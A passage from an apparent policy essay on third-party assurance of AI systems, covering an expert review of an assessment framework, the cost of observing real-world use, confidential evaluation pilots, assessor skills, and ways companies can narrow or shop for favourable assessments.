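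Six experts in assurance, auditing or governance then watched a ten-minute presentation on the framework and were mostly positive. This is weak evidence that the framework works, because the researchers found the experts through their own contacts and referrals, and none had tried using it. Their criticisms are more informative. One said the framework was less suitable for general-purpose AI, and another could not "fathom" any organisation they had worked with agreeing to third-party assurance. Three thought assessors might make errors, for instance because their judgements differed. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that only a long study of organisations acting on the recommendations could show that the framework improves anything.

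### What it would cost to look at use

None of these costs is a reason to avoid studying use altogether, but together they explain why most schemes don't require it.

The eleven interviews in the two trials lasted one to two hours each, or 11 to 22 hours in total, not counting analysis. That is little time to spend assessing a tool that decides who gets housing, but a lot for one that tags documents. Observing people at work takes longer, and an assessor may have to repeat some of it after an update or a change of staff.

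Companies keep some information from outsiders for reasons such as security and trade secrets, but there are ways to share it safely. MINT Research describes a pilot with AVERI, an organisation that promotes AI auditing, in which Google DeepMind let an outside evaluator test a model without Google seeing the test questions. This protects the test from a developer that might train its model to pass. It doesn't give assessors access to the places where customers use the system, because a developer can open only its own records. If the customer is a hospital, for example, the hospital must agree before an assessor can watch its nurses, and a law that binds only developers gives it no reason to agree.

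*Skills.* Desai distinguishes technical evaluators, who understand how models behave, from assurance professionals, who know how to check controls and records. Desai thinks neither group is automatically qualified to assess every part of an AI system. Studying how people use a system also requires skill in interviewing and observation. In the housing trial, one user doubted that their answers had helped because some of the questions were so far from their usual way of thinking. A skilled interviewer would have asked about the user's day at work instead, but few auditors have trained to do this.

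The Center for Democracy and Technology (2025), a group that campaigns on technology and civil rights, notes that assessing a system against a defined standard can be very effective at prompting action, for example when the result determines whether a product may enter a market. A regulator can act when a number falls below a threshold, but will find it harder to act on a thirty-page account of how recruiters feel about a ranking, or to compare that account with another company's. The Center also values open-ended investigation because it can reveal when the established measures are missing something. An assessor can combine the two by using fixed measures in every workplace and interviews to explain surprising results.

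The more an assessment depends on judgement, the easier it is for a company to hire an assessor whose judgement it likes. Companies can also evade narrow duties, as employers in New York did by deciding that the law did not cover their hiring tools. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could neglect the harms that most affect people and protect AI companies more than the public. It cites New York's law as an example of one too narrow in scope to change much.

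A company can also evade scrutiny by choosing which part of its system is assessed. It might pay for a thorough assessment of a model and then advertise the product built on it as "independently assured", without making a false statement about the assessment. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* acknowledges that it is hard to predict how people will use or misuse an AI system in different settings, so even an honest assessor of a model would struggle to cover the product.

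With almost no extra work, assessors could state on the first page of every assurance report what they assessed. They would name the version, the use and the users, list what the assessment left out, and say whether anyone had observed the system in use. Illinois could require this in the published summaries, and the six companies could ask their auditors for it before the first reports appear. A hospital could then see immediately whether a report on a model contained evidence from any hospital and, if not, decide whether to collect some itself.
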